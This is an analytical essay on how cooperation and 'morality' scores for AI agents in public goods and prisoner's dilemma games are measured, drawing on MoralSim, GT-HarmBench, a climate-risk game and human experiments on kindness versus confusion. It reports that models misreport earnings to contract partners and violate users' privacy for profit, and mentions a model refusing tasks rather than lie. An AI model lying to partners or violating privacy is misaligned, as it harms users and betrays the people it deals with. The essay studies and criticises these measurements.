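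These payoffs leave out the people whose emails and chats the companies might take. A higher joint total can even leave those people worse off. In the story, journalists expose the practice only when both companies violate privacy, and the scandal cuts sign-ups from 100 to 60. If John respects privacy and Kate doesn't, the public never finds out, and 75 people sign up with the company that violates it. The joint gain of 40 consists of customers whom a scandal would have kept away. To judge whether John's choice did any good, an experimenter would have to count the harm to users separately. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) does tell agents that a forbidden power source harms humans. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) lists deals that hurt everyone outside them among the risks it will study.

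### What else moves the score

The contract setting allows an unusually clean comparison of the two games, because the stakes are the same in both when the partner reports honestly. If John and Kate each earned 44 and Kate reports truthfully, John ends with 44 by reporting truthfully and 66 by reporting nothing in either game. In the public goods version without bankruptcy, all nine models reported at least 98% of their earnings on average. In the prisoner's dilemma version, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini were honest every time, but Claude was honest in 83% of months, Llama in 43%, DeepSeek-V3 in 7%, and DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen never.

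The contract and the partner's behavior are the same in both versions, but the question differs. The public goods prompt states John's earnings and then asks what amount he reports, so a model that copies the number scores as honest. The prisoner's dilemma prompt offers "Zero earnings" as option 2. Backmann and colleagues suggest that spelling out the option makes defection seem legitimate. The prompt also warns that the partners' total will shrink if both report zero, but this gives a model no reason to cheat an honest partner. Whatever the explanation, a score that falls from 100% to 0% between the two versions is weak evidence of a model's general attitude to contracts.

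When the researchers reworded the prompts, the morality score changed by an average of 1.8 points. But they tested only two models on two combinations, and in three of the four cases the original score was within two points of 0% or 100%. None of the rewordings changed whether the prompt listed the breach as an option.

The threat of bankruptcy lowered Claude's average in the moral prisoner's dilemmas from 58% to 18% but left its average in the public goods games at 74%. Against the version of Kate who always respected privacy, the threat lowered Claude's rate from 100% to 1.7%, although respecting privacy would have bankrupted Claude only if fewer than 40 people had signed up that month.

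A morality rate depends just as much on the opponents. GPT-4o-mini's overall score is 20 points higher than Claude's, but both cooperated with cooperators 79% of the time. The whole gap comes from the games against defectors, where GPT-4o-mini cooperated 74% of the time and Claude 32%. Whether this makes Claude less moral depends on what obligations the agent has and to whom.

### Rule-following as the thing measured

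The score ignores consequences, which may be correct for some duties. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) describes a widely shared assumption that we must generally keep our promises, even when breaking one would have better results overall. On that view, John should report his earnings truthfully whether honesty adds 40 units to the joint total or none. Someone who wants an agent that keeps contracts needs to know how often it keeps them, which a compliance rate measures directly.

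Someone who cares about consequences can still want such a measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes theories that judge rules by their consequences and acts by those rules. If a general practice of respecting privacy does more good than deciding case by case, a single month in which it adds nothing to the joint total is not a reason to reject it.

A compliance rate still has to be measured against the right rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we owe promissory duties only to the people we have promised, while we owe everyone the duty not to harm. John made his promise to Kate, so if she defects by never reporting her own earnings, he can reasonably argue that the contract no longer binds him. But her violations don't release him from the duty of privacy he owes to the users.

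GPT-4o's results show why the distinction is needed. In the contract prisoner's dilemma without bankruptcy, GPT-4o was honest in every month with an honest partner and in 7% of months with a cheating one. One can defend that on the ordinary view that a contract no longer binds you once your partner breaks it. In the privacy version, GPT-4o respected users' privacy 40% of the time when its rival did too, which is a plain failure if the duty is to users. MoralSim's average counts both kinds of lapse the same way.

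Varying the profit from breaking a rule also helps, since an agent that follows the rule for its own sake should keep following it when violation becomes more profitable. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts such compliance with the economic theory of deterrence, in which people obey when the expected penalty exceeds the gain and the wording of the rule makes no difference. The paper cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which more parents came late to daycare centers after the centers began fining them for it, because they took the fine as the price of permission. A scenario that spells out the profit from each violation could have a similar effect on a model.

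A study can also score rule-following and consequences separately. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small Gemma model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with different rewards. One reward subtracted 3 points whenever the agent defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. Another was the sum of both players' payoffs. They then tested the trained agents in four other games and measured how far each agent fell short of the best possible score for rule-following and for consequences.

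The agents trained on the joint payoff learned to cooperate almost regardless of the game. They followed the rule against defecting as well as agents trained to follow it, since an agent that never defects can't break that rule. But in a game where the best joint result required defection, they did poorly on the joint payoff they had been trained on. A morality score that counted cooperative choices would have given them a nearly perfect score in that game.

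### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of MoralSim on later models. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) repeats MoralSim's ranking in its literature review, with GPT-4o-mini as the most moral model and Qwen as the least. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) list MoralSim among related tests but run a different one. The models they test read high-stakes stories, such as two states negotiating over autonomous weapons, and make one choice in each. The score is the share of choices that maximize the two players' combined payoff. In the 490 stories built as prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98%, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

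These figures can't be used to extend MoralSim's ranking, because Llama-3.3-70B scored 84% in the *GT-HarmBench* prisoner's dilemmas but 24% in MoralSim's moral ones. One likely reason is that the *GT-HarmBench* stories describe the outcomes in words. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemmas and to a second type of conflict game, the share of socially best choices fell by an average of 10.6 points, though Llama's score barely changed. MoralSim also repeats the game for many months against a scripted opponent, and in half the cases that opponent always defects. The combined payoff in *GT-HarmBench* covers only the two players, so civilians at risk from autonomous weapons count only as far as the two governments' payoffs reflect them.

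Another recent test, Philosophy Bench, directly tests whether models favor duties or results. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Benedict Brady gave leading models 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a doctor who wants to bypass protocol to enroll a minor in a cancer study. Three models voted on whether each response leaned towards duty or outcomes. Claude refused tasks rather than lie, and Grok carried out almost anything users asked for. The dilemmas aren't social dilemmas with payoffs, so the results can't show how either tendency would affect an agent's own payoff or its group's.

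## Why one rate fits several different kinds of agent

Several things can raise or lower an agent's cooperation rate. The agent may value the others' payoffs, expect something in return, follow a habit or misunderstand the rules. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) give a similar list for people in public goods experiments: altruism, reciprocal responses to others' contributions, and some confusion and error. Agents that differ in these ways can have the same rate, just as a single equation with several unknowns has many solutions. Economists call this an identification problem.

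### Five agents that contribute everything

An agent plays repeated rounds of the public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, without knowing when the game will end. Its three partners follow a script and contribute all their tokens every round. The five agents below would also contribute all their tokens every round, so each has a cooperation rate of 100%.

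- *The altruist* values a token for another player at 0.6 of a token for itself. Contributing one token costs it 0.6 and gives the others 1.2, which it values at 0.72.
- *The group maximizer* wants the highest total for all four players. Each token it contributes adds 0.6 to that total.
- *The strategist* cares only about its own payoff but expects the others to copy whatever it does. Contributing everything costs it 12 tokens a round, and it believes that keeping its tokens would cost it 24 in the next round, when the others stopped contributing. (It is wrong about this, but as long as it contributes it never finds out.)
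- *The equal-splitter* contributes whatever leaves everyone with the same amount, which in this game means matching its partners. It doesn't consider what a contribution returns.
- *The confused agent* cares only about its own payoff too, but it has misread the rules. It thinks that the 1.6 tokens paid out for each token contributed all come back to itself.

The agents come apart when the experimenter changes the game. The table gives the number of tokens, out of 20, that each would contribute after a single change, assuming that the agent knows about it:

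| | Return falls to 0.3 | This is the last round | Partners give 5 each, whatever happens | Partners are fixed programs that give 20, and nobody receives their payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Group maximizer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Strategist | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-splitter | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Confused agent | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

No single change separates all five, but the four together do, since no two rows are the same.

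An experimenter who changed only the return could not tell three of the agents apart, no matter how many values they tried. The group maximizer, the strategist and the confused agent all contribute when the return is above 0.25 and stop when it is below. Each compares one token with four times the return, but for a different reason. The group maximizer counts what all four players receive, the strategist expects the three others to match its token, and the confused agent believes it gets the whole payout.

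Real agents may combine these rules or follow others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini contributed half its tokens round after round. This would fit a simple habit of splitting tokens evenly between keeping and contributing, but it would also fit other explanations, such as a cautious guess about what the other agents will do.

### What one choice reveals about the weight on others

Suppose we could rule out strategy, habit and confusion, so that only the value an agent places on others' payoffs remained. Call this value the preference weight w, where 0 means that the agent ignores the others and 1 means that it values a token for someone else as much as a token for itself. With N players and a marginal per capita return of m, contributing one token has a private effect of m − 1 and an effect on others of (N − 1) × m. The agent contributes if

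(m − 1) + w × (N − 1) × m > 0

which we can rearrange as

w > (1 − m) / ((N − 1) × m)

The right-hand side is the agent's loss divided by the others' gain. For four players it has these values:

| Marginal per capita return | Agent's loss per token | Others' gain per token | Agent contributes if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

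At a return of 0.4, an agent with a weight of 0.51 contributes everything, and so does an agent with a weight of 5. An agent with a weight of 0.49 contributes nothing, like one that doesn't care about the others at all. A single setting therefore shows only whether an agent's weight is above or below one threshold. Testing the agent at two or more returns can narrow the range. If it contributes at 0.4 but not at 0.25, its weight is between 0.5 and 1. If it contributes at 0.75 but not at 0.4, its weight is between 0.11 and 0.5.

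The threshold also depends on group size. At a return of 0.3, it is 0.78 in a group of 4 and 0.02 in a group of 100. An agent that barely values anyone else could therefore still contribute fully in the large group.

The formula predicts that each agent contributes all or nothing and switches at one point, but people don't behave so neatly. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* describes an experiment in which people made a single decision, with a return of either 0.4 or 0.8. Anyone whose weight lay between the two thresholds should have contributed only at the higher return, but average contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower at that return, a difference well within chance. Either few people had weights in that range, or something other than the weight determined what they gave. Studies that vary the return more widely, or fit a preference weight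 to many choices, have to allow for this.

### How economists separated kindness from confusion

In a standard public goods game, the best selfish move is to contribute nothing, so a player who makes a mistake can only contribute too much. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, pointed out that such mistakes don't average out and that experimenters may count them as cooperation. A player who picks a number at random contributes half the endowment on average. In the 237 published games that Burton-Chellew and West (2021) collected for *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, people contributed an average of 49% in the first round.

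Andreoni tried to measure how much of the cooperation was kindness by removing the reasons for it. Groups of five students played ten rounds with a return of 0.5, and a computer reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation. There were 40 students in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Average contribution | Decisions to give something |
|---|---|---|
| Paid their earnings | 44% | 72% |
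| Paid their earnings and shown their rank in the group | 23% | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 13% | 26% |

When Andreoni paid students by rank, the one with the highest score in the group received 95 cents and the one with the lowest received 65. Contributing nothing still earned a student the most money, but the payments always added up to the same amount, so cooperating could no longer make the group richer. Andreoni therefore attributed any remaining contributions to confusion. Other students saw their rank but were paid normally. He attributed their additional cooperation to kindness, because the two groups had the same information and differed only in how they were paid. The rest of the cooperation could be due to either kindness or confusion.

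On average over the ten rounds, 43% of the decisions to give something were attributed to kindness and 33% to confusion, while 23% could have been either. Confusion's share fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last. Andreoni concluded that contributions fell in the later rounds because kind players gave up when others didn't reciprocate.

The method can misclassify people. One student in the pay-by-rank condition switched from contributing nothing to contributing everything to "give others a chance", and was counted as confused. The ambiguous category is also large, because merely showing people their rank cut contributions from 44% to 23%. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* also saw their rank, in their record of past rounds. If language models react as the students did, part of these agents' low cooperation rate came from seeing it.

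Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used a simpler control. Twenty students played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. The experimenters told these 32 that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and announced the amount before each decision. A student got back half of each token contributed, lost the other half, and benefited no other player. Houser and Kurzban concede, however, that a generous student might have contributed to save the experimenters money.

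Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. If confusion is the same in both conditions, it explains 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of the contributions in the game with people. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers but from 62% to 51% with people. By the same calculation, confusion explains about three-quarters of the first-round contributions and about a quarter of those in the last round. Houser and Kurzban concluded that falling confusion could explain the entire decline, whereas Andreoni had attributed much of it to kind players becoming disappointed.

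That conclusion assumes that subjects are equally confused whether they play with computers or people. Houser and Kurzban note that the game may be easier to understand with computers, and if so, 54% is too low. In a comment on Houser and Kurzban's paper, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information subjects needed to understand the game and found that learning under these conditions explained 41% of the change in contributions over time. They consider this a lower bound.

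In 2013, Burton-Chellew and West went further and hid from subjects that they were playing a public goods game with each other. Subjects simply put virtual coins into a "black box" and received uncertain amounts back. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* that contributions began at around 40–50% and fell to about 15%, both in the black box and in the ordinary game, where subjects could see what the others gave. Contributions went down when the experimenters told subjects more about how contributions benefited others.

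Two groups with the same average can have different reasons for it, which is the identification problem again. So the similarity doesn't confirm that people in the ordinary game were also just learning by trial and error, as Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge. It does remove a reason for believing in altruism, since the same contributions can arise without it. Later analyses of individual choices found some differences. For example, people who could see the others' decisions but not their payoffs responded to those decisions to some extent.

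Games in which each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the contributor provide more direct evidence of confusion, because selfish and altruistic players should both contribute everything. In the ten such games in the 2021 collection, people began by contributing 66%. Altruism can't explain why they held back the rest, though spite could.

The other main finding from 2021 is harder to interpret. Contributions fell faster in games where a player's own choice accounted for more of the possible variation in that player's payoff. Burton-Chellew and West measure this influence as

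influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + (N − 1) × m)

and argue that greater influence makes it easier to learn from one's own payoffs. But influence ranks games in exactly the same order as the threshold for w. If the threshold is t, influence is t/(1 + t). The games in which a confused player should learn fastest are therefore also the ones in which contributing takes the most altruism. The black box helps here because its players don't know that anyone else benefits. With three players and a return of 0.4, their contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With twelve players and the same return, they ended at just over 50%. Influence thus does affect learning, although this doesn't show that learning explains the whole pattern in ordinary games.

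### The replies

In *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, Camerer (2013) replied that evidence from other experiments, different cultures and brain studies supports the view that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) had already compared a limited-information game with the standard one and found that simple learning couldn't produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when others do.

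The dispute then moved to conditional cooperation. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divide into the same types, including apparent conditional cooperators, when their partners are computers. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with subjects who had to pass a quiz before playing. The types then differed, and subjects contributed more when playing with people than with computers. By the researchers' own measure, no more than 4% of subjects misunderstood the game.

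Other measures give much higher figures. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments, 74% of subjects passed the quiz and then got another question wrong. That question asked whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others contribute (it doesn't). Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that subjects still gave substantial amounts to computers, and that there was no comparison group with less instruction. Wang and colleagues think social norms may explain the giving to computers. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, they argue that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

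Clearer instructions don't always change behavior, though. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes an experiment in which researchers told some people which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's. Those people contributed about as much as people who weren't told. This counts against the idea that most contributors would stop contributing if they knew which strategy earned them the most.

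None of these studies settles what share of human cooperation comes from confusion. There may be no single answer, since the share changes with the round, the instructions and the test of understanding. But the studies all imply that the contribution rate alone can't measure that share. Even Burton-Chellew, the most skeptical of altruism among these researchers, cautioned in Narain's *Confusion about money* that the results don't necessarily mean people are selfish.

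Experimenters can use the same controls on language models, with some adjustments. Telling a model that its partners are computers changes little, because in self-play they already are. The prompt should instead make clear that nobody receives the partners' payoffs. Even then, a model may contribute out of habit, as the equal-splitter does, so a wasted contribution doesn't prove that the model is confused. It helps to ask the model separately what a token returns to itself, what it returns to the group, and whether the others can react before the round ends. Andreoni needed different students for each condition because people remember earlier games, but a model can play every version without any memory of the others.

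### Does the cause matter if the rate is high?

An agent's "motive" can simply mean the rule that connects its situation to its choice, whether or not the model has feelings. If an agent always contributes, its partners receive the same tokens whether it is generous, calculating or confused. The motive still matters in practice because agents with different rules behave differently when the situation changes.

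Suppose a company has tested the five agents above and found that all of them contribute everything. It then uses groups of four identical agents for a task in which the return is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Four altruists would now keep their tokens and end with 20 each, although they would have had 24 each if they had all contributed everything. If the return falls to 0.2, each contributed token reduces the group's total by 0.2, but four equal-splitters that start by contributing everything will continue to do so and end with 16 each. Their cooperation rate would still be 100%, although each would have 20 if none of them contributed.

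The strategist contributes as long as it expects a response, so it may stop when it meets agents it will never deal with again. Something like this may be why Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the final round of the 25-model comparison. A new version of the confused agent that is better at arithmetic may work out that contributing lowers its own payoff and stop, without caring any less about the group than before.

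A plain cooperation rate is enough to predict what the same model will do in the same game, with the same payoffs, wording, partners and number of rounds. If an agent cooperates in 90 of 100 independent runs, another 100 runs will usually give a rate within about 8 percentage points of that, whatever the reason for its cooperation. A company that always runs the same workflow can compare rates directly to see which of two prompts leads to more contributions.

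Cooperation rates sometimes predict behavior in a new setting too, as Kumar and colleagues found for teams working under a shared budget. Such a correlation is useful for choosing among similar models for similar work, even if nobody knows why it holds. But the correlation alone doesn't show where it will fail, and it may not have been tested on agents that have to give up more to cooperate or that deal with unfamiliar partners.

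## Changing the agent's cost and the group's benefit one at a time

In an ordinary public goods game, raising the marginal per capita return both lowers the agent's cost of contributing and raises the benefit to the others. With four players and a return of 0.4, contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.2 in total. At a return of 0.8, it costs 0.2 and brings them 2.4. If the agent then contributes more, it may be responding to the greater benefit for others or just to the lower cost. To find out which, the experimenter needs a game where one can change while the other stays the same.

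### Separate returns for the giver and the others

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, used such a game with 32 students. A student earned 5 cents for each token kept. A contributed token paid the giver an internal return of 2 or 4 cents and each other group member an external return of between 2 and 12 cents. The internal return alone therefore determined the cost of giving (3 cents or 1 cent), while the external return and the group size determined what the others gained.

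Each student made ten decisions on one sheet, dividing 25 tokens each time. They got no feedback in between, and the throw of a ten-sided die selected the one decision that counted. Since nobody could react to anybody else, a purely strategic player had no reason to contribute. The table lists the ten decisions by the ratio of the giver's cost to the others' total gain:

| Group size | Cost to giver | Gain to each other member | Others' total gain | Cost ÷ total gain | Average contribution (of 25) |
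|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.17 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.08 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 0.06 | 14.3 |

Students responded to both the cost of giving and the benefit to others, and most strongly to the cost. In groups of four where each other member gained 2 cents, cutting the cost from 3 cents to 1 raised the average contribution from 4.9 tokens to 10.7. Students responded less consistently to the benefit. When the cost was 3 cents, raising each other member's gain from 2 cents to 6 more than doubled contributions. When the cost was 1 cent, raising the gain from 2 cents to 4 had no effect in groups of four, and contributions rose only when the gain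 reached 6.

These figures show how misleading an ordinary change in the return can be. In a group of four, going from a return of 0.4 to 0.8 raised contributions from 4.9 to 10.6. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that people had responded to the doubled benefit. But the lower cost on its own had already brought contributions to 10.7, and doubling the benefit after that added nothing. (The split might look different if the benefit rose first, a combination that the researchers didn't test.)

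An agent with a fixed preference weight should respond only to the ratio of its cost to the others' total gain. Contributions roughly follow that ratio, averaging 6.4 tokens where it is 0.50 and 11 where it is 0.17. But in each of the table's three pairs of decisions with the same cost and total gain, the students gave more when one person received the whole gain than when three people shared it.

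Goeree and colleagues then fitted a model in which each student values the others' earnings at some fraction of their own and also makes errors, which are less likely the more money they lose the student. The best estimate of that fraction was 0.10, so a typical student would give up 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. A student who valued others' earnings at that fraction and never made errors would contribute everything in the last three rows of the table and nothing in the other seven. Under the model, the sizable contributions in those seven rows are due to error.

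A selfish player who makes mistakes will contribute more when giving becomes cheaper, because the mistakes cost less. That player has no reason to react to what others receive, so the evidence for altruism is the response to the external return and to the group size. That response also counts against a pure "warm glow", in which people enjoy giving regardless of what it achieves. Estimates for individual students ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and three students contributed nothing in any of the ten decisions.

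An experimenter can give a language model the same ten decisions, because a prompt can state the two returns separately. Two large studies of language models test more extreme cases. One includes situations where paying benefits nobody, and the other makes helping free.

### Paying when there is nothing to protect

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps the units they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys those units with a probability p given in the prompt. Nobody gets their contributions back in either case. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round, which the researchers call the fair share.

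A group that pays exactly 120 keeps 20 units per player for certain. A group that pays nothing keeps 40 per player with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40 × (1 − p) on average. That comes to 36 units at a risk of 0.1 and only 4 at a risk of 0.9. The two plans are equal when

40 × (1 − p) = 20, that is, when p = 0.5

The best total contribution for the group is either 0 or 120 units, because a pool of 60 doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely, and contributions beyond 120 add no benefit. The best total jumps from 0 to 120 when the risk passes 0.5. The same threshold applies to one player whose five partners all contribute their fair share. Above 0.5, even a completely selfish player in that position does best by contributing too.

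Huynh and colleagues first had six copies of each model play at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level:

| Model | Paid at risk 0 (of 40) | Paid at risk 0.1 | Paid at risk 0.9 | Games reaching the target | Attainable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
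| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

At zero risk, a contribution costs the agent its full amount and has no effect on anyone else, so a generous agent has no more reason to contribute than a selfish one. Four of the five models nevertheless paid between 18 and 37 units each. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, but paid the same 20 units whether the risk was 10% or 90%. In the original 2008 version of the game, played by people, groups reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

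The last two columns show that models with the same success rate can play very differently. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game. The Gemini agents contributed exactly 20 units nearly every time, so they lost nothing at high risk and lost 21% overall only because they also contributed at low risk, when the target wasn't worth reaching. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target in the sixth or seventh round, after which each agent contributed another 13 units on average. Averaged over all risk levels, the Grok agents contributed 88% of their endowment and the Gemini agents 50%. A ranking by cooperation rate would therefore put Grok well ahead, even though its agents kept 5 units each, compared with 20 for the Gemini agents.

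Groups with similar cooperation rates can also have opposite outcomes. The Qwen agents contributed 46% of their endowment, only slightly less than the Gemini agents, but reached the target in 2 of 110 games. They contributed 2 units in nearly every round but almost always nothing in the last one, which typically left the pool at 108. At a risk of 0.9, this left them with about 2.2 units each on average, compared with 4 if nobody had contributed.

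These losses are calculated for agents that are indifferent to risk, but a cautious agent might reasonably prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this preference requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, on the standard scale where 0 is indifference to risk and 1 means that every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Caution could therefore explain Gemini's losses at a risk of 0.1, but not payments at zero risk or Grok's payments into a pool that was already full.

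### What the agents were trying to do

The original prompt did not state a goal. It called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and mentioned an average of 2 units per round. Any of these might have led the agents to contribute, so the researchers changed each one separately.

Neutral wording made little difference to most models. At zero risk, Claude still contributed 18 units and Gemini 19.9. Removing the two passages that suggested an equal split didn't lower any model's average contribution. Without those passages, Qwen's groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, but their average payoff fell from 10.8 units to 5.2 because they contributed far more than they needed to.

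Adding a purely selfish goal to the neutral wording had a much larger effect. The new prompt told the agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered:

| Paid with the selfish goal (of 40) | Risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
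| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk once they had a selfish goal, so they could evidently recognize that paying was pointless. Their earlier payments are therefore weak evidence of either confusion or kindness. They look more like a default response to a prompt that describes a shared target but doesn't say what the agent should aim for. Grok kept paying with the selfish goal, so a missing goal can't explain its payments.

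The researchers didn't try the opposite instruction, to maximize the group's total. At zero risk, paying nothing also achieves that goal. If this instruction reduced the payments as much as the selfish one did, then stating any clear objective would be enough to reduce them. If the agents kept paying, they would seem to treat "help the group" as a reason to contribute without checking whether contributing helps.

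Even with the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the full fair share at high risk. At least Claude and Gemini could compare the payoffs. In separate calls during games with the original prompt, the researchers asked agents which gives more on average: paying 2 units every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. Qwen and Grok were right less than half the time, and mostly said that paying nothing was better even at a risk of 0.9. At a risk of 0.1, Claude, Gemini and Luna said in 97% of their answers from the first and fifth rounds that paying nothing was better, but the agents that gave those answers still went on paying about 20 units each.

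The question makes the problem easier because it supplies both outcomes and asks for a comparison. An agent choosing a move has to think of the comparison itself. The question also doesn't ask what the agent should do given its partners' likely behavior. But all five models recited the rules without a mistake, so an experimenter who used a quiz on the rules to rule out confusion would have passed them all.

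### Scripted partners and mixed groups

To test whether the models adjust to what their partners do, Huynh and colleagues placed one agent with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripted. In some games the partners never contributed, so the pool could not reach 120. In others they each contributed 4 units every round, so the pool filled up without the agent's help. In both cases the agent does best by contributing nothing, and its contributions benefit nobody. The agent still contributed something in all 500 games of these two kinds.

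The early payments are excusable, because an agent that doesn't know its partners has to find out what they will do. By the end of the sixth round, however, the record of past contributions nearly always showed that the outcome could no longer change:

| Units paid per game | Partners pay 4: before → after the outcome is fixed | Partners pay nothing: before → after the outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|
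| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 → 1.1 | 7.7 → 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 → 0.0 | 13.6 → 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 → 0.0 | 8.5 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 → 8.1 | 17.8 → 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 → 16.2 | 19.6 → 11.1 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost completely stopped contributing. Qwen and Grok continued, and Grok contributed close to the maximum even though the pool was already full. No belief about the partners can justify this, but the agents may have miscalculated how much was in the pool. The prompt didn't include a running total, so they had to add up dozens of numbers to work it out. Showing the total would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

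A third kind of partner always paid the fair share. Here the agent's best choice depends on the risk, and is 0 units below 0.5 and 20 above it. No model's average payment changed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. Across the three kinds of partner, the partners' behavior explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what Claude, Gemini, Luna and Qwen paid, and the risk explained at most 5%, including its interaction with the partners. For an agent that always made the best choice, the risk would have explained half. These models were therefore adapting to something, just not to the stakes. (Grok mostly repeated its opening move, whatever its partners did.)

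In 47 of these 50 games, Qwen contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. At a risk of 0.9, it had a 10% chance of keeping its remaining 22 units, worth 2.2 on average. Contributing 2 more would have left it with 20 units for certain. That final contribution would have had a private effect of +17.8 and an effect on others of +90, so it is hard to call withholding it selfish.

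Games that mixed two models showed that whether a contribution is wasted depends on the rest of the group. Six Gemini agents never missed the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents split the target exactly and left nothing to cover a missed payment. Groups of five Grok agents and one Qwen agent reached it every time, and even a single Grok agent among five Qwen agents was enough in 25 of 30 games. Grok's extra payments gain nothing when it plays with copies of itself, but they can make up the shortfall in a group that includes an unreliable member.

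This left the Grok agents with less than the others in their games, because whoever contributes less in a given game always ends up with more. Some models also took advantage of them. Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, compared with about 19 when grouped with five agents of another model. Gemini and Claude also contributed less, but mostly because they stopped once the group was sure to reach the target.

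### Which agents get copied

If companies replace agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more, how today's models behave affects which models are common later. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs from their games. In the simulation, each agent is compared with another chosen at random. The more the other agent earns, the more likely the first is to switch to its model. New models rarely enter, so all agents use the same model nearly all of the time.

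When the whole population is a single group of six, Qwen does best and is the dominant model 47% of the time at a risk of 0.9 and 89% at a risk of 0.1. This is bad for the group, because at a risk of 0.9 the population reaches the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents who meet in random groups of six, Gemini takes over almost completely at risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and the population can always reach the target.

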